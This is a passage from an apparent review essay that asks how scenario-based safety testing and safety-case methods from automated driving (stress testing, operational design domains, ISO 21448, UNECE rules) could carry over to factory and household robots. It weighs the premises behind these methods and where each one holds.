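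Developers combine such results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes one format, a matrix that gives a pass or fail for each test case, with evidence of how well the tests cover the operational design domain. *When and How Severely* (2026) adds a separate limit for each type of scenario. For a driving VLA, a single limit on sensor noise was stricter than necessary in four of six scenarios. Kim's formula for the friction a factory arm needs could serve as a similar limit.

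A UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation is built around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and roads, and monitor their vehicles in service. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. A search algorithm can therefore supply evidence for a safety case, but passing a test isn't enough to show that the car is safe.

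Some driving researchers doubt that the evidence is good enough even for cars. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that nobody has a sound rule for when to stop testing scenarios, and that testers can cover a full list of scenarios and still not know how much risk remains. They also cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of bugs would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years. Removing many such bugs may make a car hardly any safer. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) finds no agreed basis for comparing what different test methods contribute to a safety assessment.

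### The argument for using these methods on robots

Several researchers expect the methods to work beyond cars. Feng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that theirs might suit other types of robot "with similar features". Shuo Feng later named medical robotics and aerospace, in Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023). Corso and colleagues include manufacturing and household robots among the intended uses of their deep-learning method for rare events, although they tested it on a pendulum.

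Some robot researchers have already borrowed tools from automated driving. *Scenario Execution for Robotics* (2024) runs tests of mobile robots written in OpenSCENARIO 2. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, apply ISO 21448 to a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One language model writes the layouts, a second criticises them, and a simulator runs the robot in them. If the robot does badly, the first model writes similar layouts; otherwise, it writes different ones. The failures become evidence for a safety case whose top requirement is zero collisions. The test of a four-legged robot by He and colleagues also resembles Feng's approach, since a network that predicts failure chooses the terrain step by step.

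These examples all concern robots that move around. The case for using the full set of driving methods on a robot depends on five premises, which hold to different degrees in a car, a factory cell and a home:

| Premise | Driving | Factory cell | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest set of parameters describes each scenario | Mostly | Yes | Only for narrow skills |
| Testers can measure how often scenarios occur | For ordinary traffic | Until the product changes | Not yet |
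| Failure is easy to recognise | Crashes are, fault is not | Usually | Falls are, most other failures are not |
| The simulator is right about what causes failure | Disputed | For some tasks | For few tasks |
| Task and policy stay fixed long enough | Between software updates | During a production run | Rarely |

### Few parameters

A cut-in takes only a few numbers to describe, such as the gap between the cars and their speeds. Hodge and colleagues' robot arena is nearly as simple, with at most ten added obstacles and twenty tiles. SceneSmith's rooms average 71 objects. In a kitchen with that many, the objects' positions and directions alone take 213 numbers, and the tester must also describe their shapes, the light and the instruction.

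Driving can be complex too. O'Kelly and colleagues needed 404 numbers just to describe how other people drive. The methods work because few of the variables matter for any one crash. Feng and colleagues note that about 91.5% of fatal injuries in US traffic in 2018 came from crashes involving one or two vehicles. Robot failures might also depend on a few critical moments, such as the grasp and the release. If so, a program could change the friction or the object's position only at those moments and leave everything else as it usually is.

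This approach seems promising for inserting a plug, where the part's shape and position account for many failures, and for walking, where an adversary chooses only a few numbers at a time. It is more doubtful for a VLA, because a coloured lamp or a mirror affects the camera images throughout the task, so there may be no short critical moment at which to change it. Testers also don't know in advance which of the 71 objects will confuse the policy, whereas in driving they can be fairly sure that the nearest vehicles matter most.

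### Measured frequencies

Driving has a great advantage over robot manipulation because traffic happens in public, where engineers can record it. According to Michigan Engineering, sensors at junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit record passing road users and supply data for simulations. Engineers can also record parts on a conveyor, but they can't put a camera in every kitchen.

Even the driving data cover a narrow range of conditions. Feng and colleagues used only their recordings of motorway driving at 20 to 40 m/s, in daylight and on dry roads, so their crash rates don't apply to snow or city streets. The data also come from human drivers, so they don't show how people behave around automated cars. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own recordings. Data from homes without robots would have this problem too if owners tidy up for a robot.

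A car company can restrict its cars to the conditions it has measured. A robot company could try this too, for example by allowing only dry counters and rigid objects. This would remove some dangerous scenes, but it wouldn't show how common the remaining ones are. Zhao and colleagues describe this kind of restriction, called an operational design domain, as a set of conditions without a stated probability distribution. Two homes can both have dry counters and only rigid objects, while one has a single mug on the counter and the other has thirty.

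O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their failure probability is "only meaningful insofar as the base distribution" can be estimated. They add that their method can still find dangerous scenarios efficiently if that distribution is somewhat wrong. Someone testing a household robot can therefore use the method to look for dangerous scenarios today, but will need data to estimate the base distribution before the failure probability is meaningful.

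### Recognisable failures

A crash is much easier to detect than a badly placed mug. It is also easier to prove from a recording, as Corso and colleagues explain in their survey. "Never hit anything" is a safety property, meaning that a single recorded event can prove a violation. "Eventually put the mug on the rack" is a liveness property, which no finite recording can prove was violated, because the robot might still succeed later. Testers solve this by setting a time limit, but then a slow, careful robot may fail where a hasty one passes.

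But blame can be hard to assign in driving too. O'Kelly and colleagues ask whether a car is wrong to run a red light, without harming anyone, to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. They avoid the question of blame by measuring only the time to collision. However, they measure it from the centre of the car, which gives lower values for sideswipes than for front or rear collisions, and their search produced many sideswipes, as would be expected. The legal requirement in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment* covers only collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Deciding whether a collision was preventable requires a comparison with what a human driver could have done.

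Some robot failures are equally clear, such as a humanoid falling or a plug not ending up in its socket. For household chores, a tester can start with rules about harm, such as keeping knives away from children and never pressing on a person with more than a set force. Methods from automated driving can then search for violations of those rules, while people or language models judge whether the chore was done properly. The rules leave out a lot of what an owner cares about, such as a tidy kitchen, which nobody has specified formally. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) warn in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that behaving "as desired" is an ambiguous requirement until somebody specifies it formally.

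### A simulator that is right about failures

A driving simulator mostly has to predict movement until two objects touch. O'Kelly and colleagues end a rollout when the car hits something, so errors in the physics of the crash can't affect the result. For a robot arm, the difficult part is predicting what happens after contact, such as whether a mug slips, tips or sticks. Physics engines are least reliable at this, as the cans that flew out of baskets showed.

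Feng and colleagues' test-track method also carries over only partly to robot arms. They drive a real car among virtual traffic, so the simulator doesn't have to model the car. A tester could similarly show virtual people to a walking robot that has to avoid them, or to an arm that has to stop when someone comes near. But a tester can't study grasping this way, because a real gripper can't hold a virtual object.

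Realism is disputed in driving too. When Fremont and colleagues reran simulated failures on a test track, only 62.5% of the runs were unsafe. *WM-Cov* (2026), which covers driving scenes produced by generative models, requires an audit before a dangerous-looking event counts as evidence. The audit separates valid failures from duplicates, invalid scenarios and generator errors. Robot testers could adopt this audit almost unchanged.

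A crude simulator can still be useful. Hodge and colleagues cite earlier work in which a low-fidelity simulation found bugs in a robot's navigation system. Like an oracle's false alarms, a simulator's errors matter much less for finding failures than for counting them. The premise may also hold better for some robot tasks than a comparison of cars with kitchens suggests, since the four printed shapes also failed on real arms.

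### A fixed task and policy

An estimate applies only to the policy that was tested. Feng and colleagues note that changing an automated car's configuration may require a completely new test process, and a company may update a robot's VLA as often as a car's configuration changes. A household robot's tasks also change, and a database of towel-folding scenes is of little use for testing how the robot loads a dishwasher.

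Two existing methods handle changes of policy well. Feng and colleagues trained their 2023 test environment for one driving program, then used it on another without any adjustment. It still gave an accurate estimate about 1,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. Lee and colleagues' differential stress testing compares two versions of a system by running two simulations in parallel and searching for the most likely disturbances that make the new version fail but not the old one. They used it to compare a prototype of ACAS X with its predecessor. A robot developer could use it to find failures that retraining caused.

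Neither answer covers new tasks. This hardly matters during a factory production run, because the arm does the same job thousands of times a day. But a home robot that takes spoken requests may be given a task that nobody has tested. Its developer could test skills such as grasping, pouring and carrying separately, but a robot that passes each test can still fail when it combines them, for example by pouring before it has turned the cup upright.

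### Method by method

The premises don't all matter for every method, so some methods can move to homes now while others can't:

| Method | Factory cell | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario languages and falsification | As they stand | As they stand, if testers add objects and wording |
| Adaptive stress testing | As it stands | With a rough model of which disturbances are common |
| Differential stress testing | As it stands | With the same rough model |
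| Operational design domain | As it stands | With conditions that the robot can check itself |
| Test environment built from recorded traffic | With logs of parts in place of traffic | Needs household logs that don't yet exist |
| Failure probability in ordinary use | Valid for the current product | A number without meaning for now |
| ISO 21448 process | As guidance | For known hazards only |

Scenic and VerifAI can find failures without data on how often each scene occurs in practice. A tester can write "a mug within 30 cm of the sink, facing any direction" as easily as "a car 10 to 30 m ahead". Without such data, the probabilities in the program only determine which scenes are tested.

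Adaptive stress testing can rank failures correctly even when the tester misjudges how large disturbances usually are. If pushes follow a normal distribution centred on zero, doubling the assumed standard deviation divides every penalty by four and leaves the order of the failures unchanged. A tester who doesn't know how hard people usually push a humanoid can therefore still find its most likely fall from pushes. The order can change if the search also includes slippery floors, because it then depends on how common slips are compared with pushes. The method also tends to return unavoidable failures, and this will carry over to robots, so the feasibility checks for robot scenes remain necessary.

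An operational design domain for a home has to be defined by conditions the robot can detect. A car can use a map to tell whether it is on a motorway, but a robot can't apply the condition "no transparent cups" if its cameras can't see transparent cups. Owners can't be relied on to apply such conditions either, because they won't read a long list of exclusions before asking the robot for a drink.

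The methods of O'Kelly and Feng would run on a household robot, which makes their results easy to misuse. If the distribution of kitchens were invented, the methods could return a failure probability that looks precise but is several times too low, and running the program 1,000 times faster would not correct the error.

Such a number can sometimes still help to compare two policies. Suppose policy A fails in 1% of clear scenes and 5% of cluttered ones, while policy B fails in 0.5% and 10%. A fails less often overall if more than about 9% of scenes are cluttered, and B does otherwise, so a comparison under an invented mix could favour the wrong policy. If B failed less often in both kinds of scene, it would be better under any mix.

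ISO 21448 also carries over only in part. Developers can follow its procedure for a robot that spills hot water just as they would for a car that misses a pedestrian, by recording the hazard, finding the conditions that trigger it and checking the repair. But they can't meet the acceptance criterion for unknown hazards with a failure probability that isn't based on data. A robot company can gather some of that data by starting with supervised robots in a few homes, recording every failure and near miss, and allowing more tasks only as the record grows. The UN rules already require manufacturers of automated cars to monitor them in service, and household robots would need this monitoring more, because their developers know much less about them at the time of sale.
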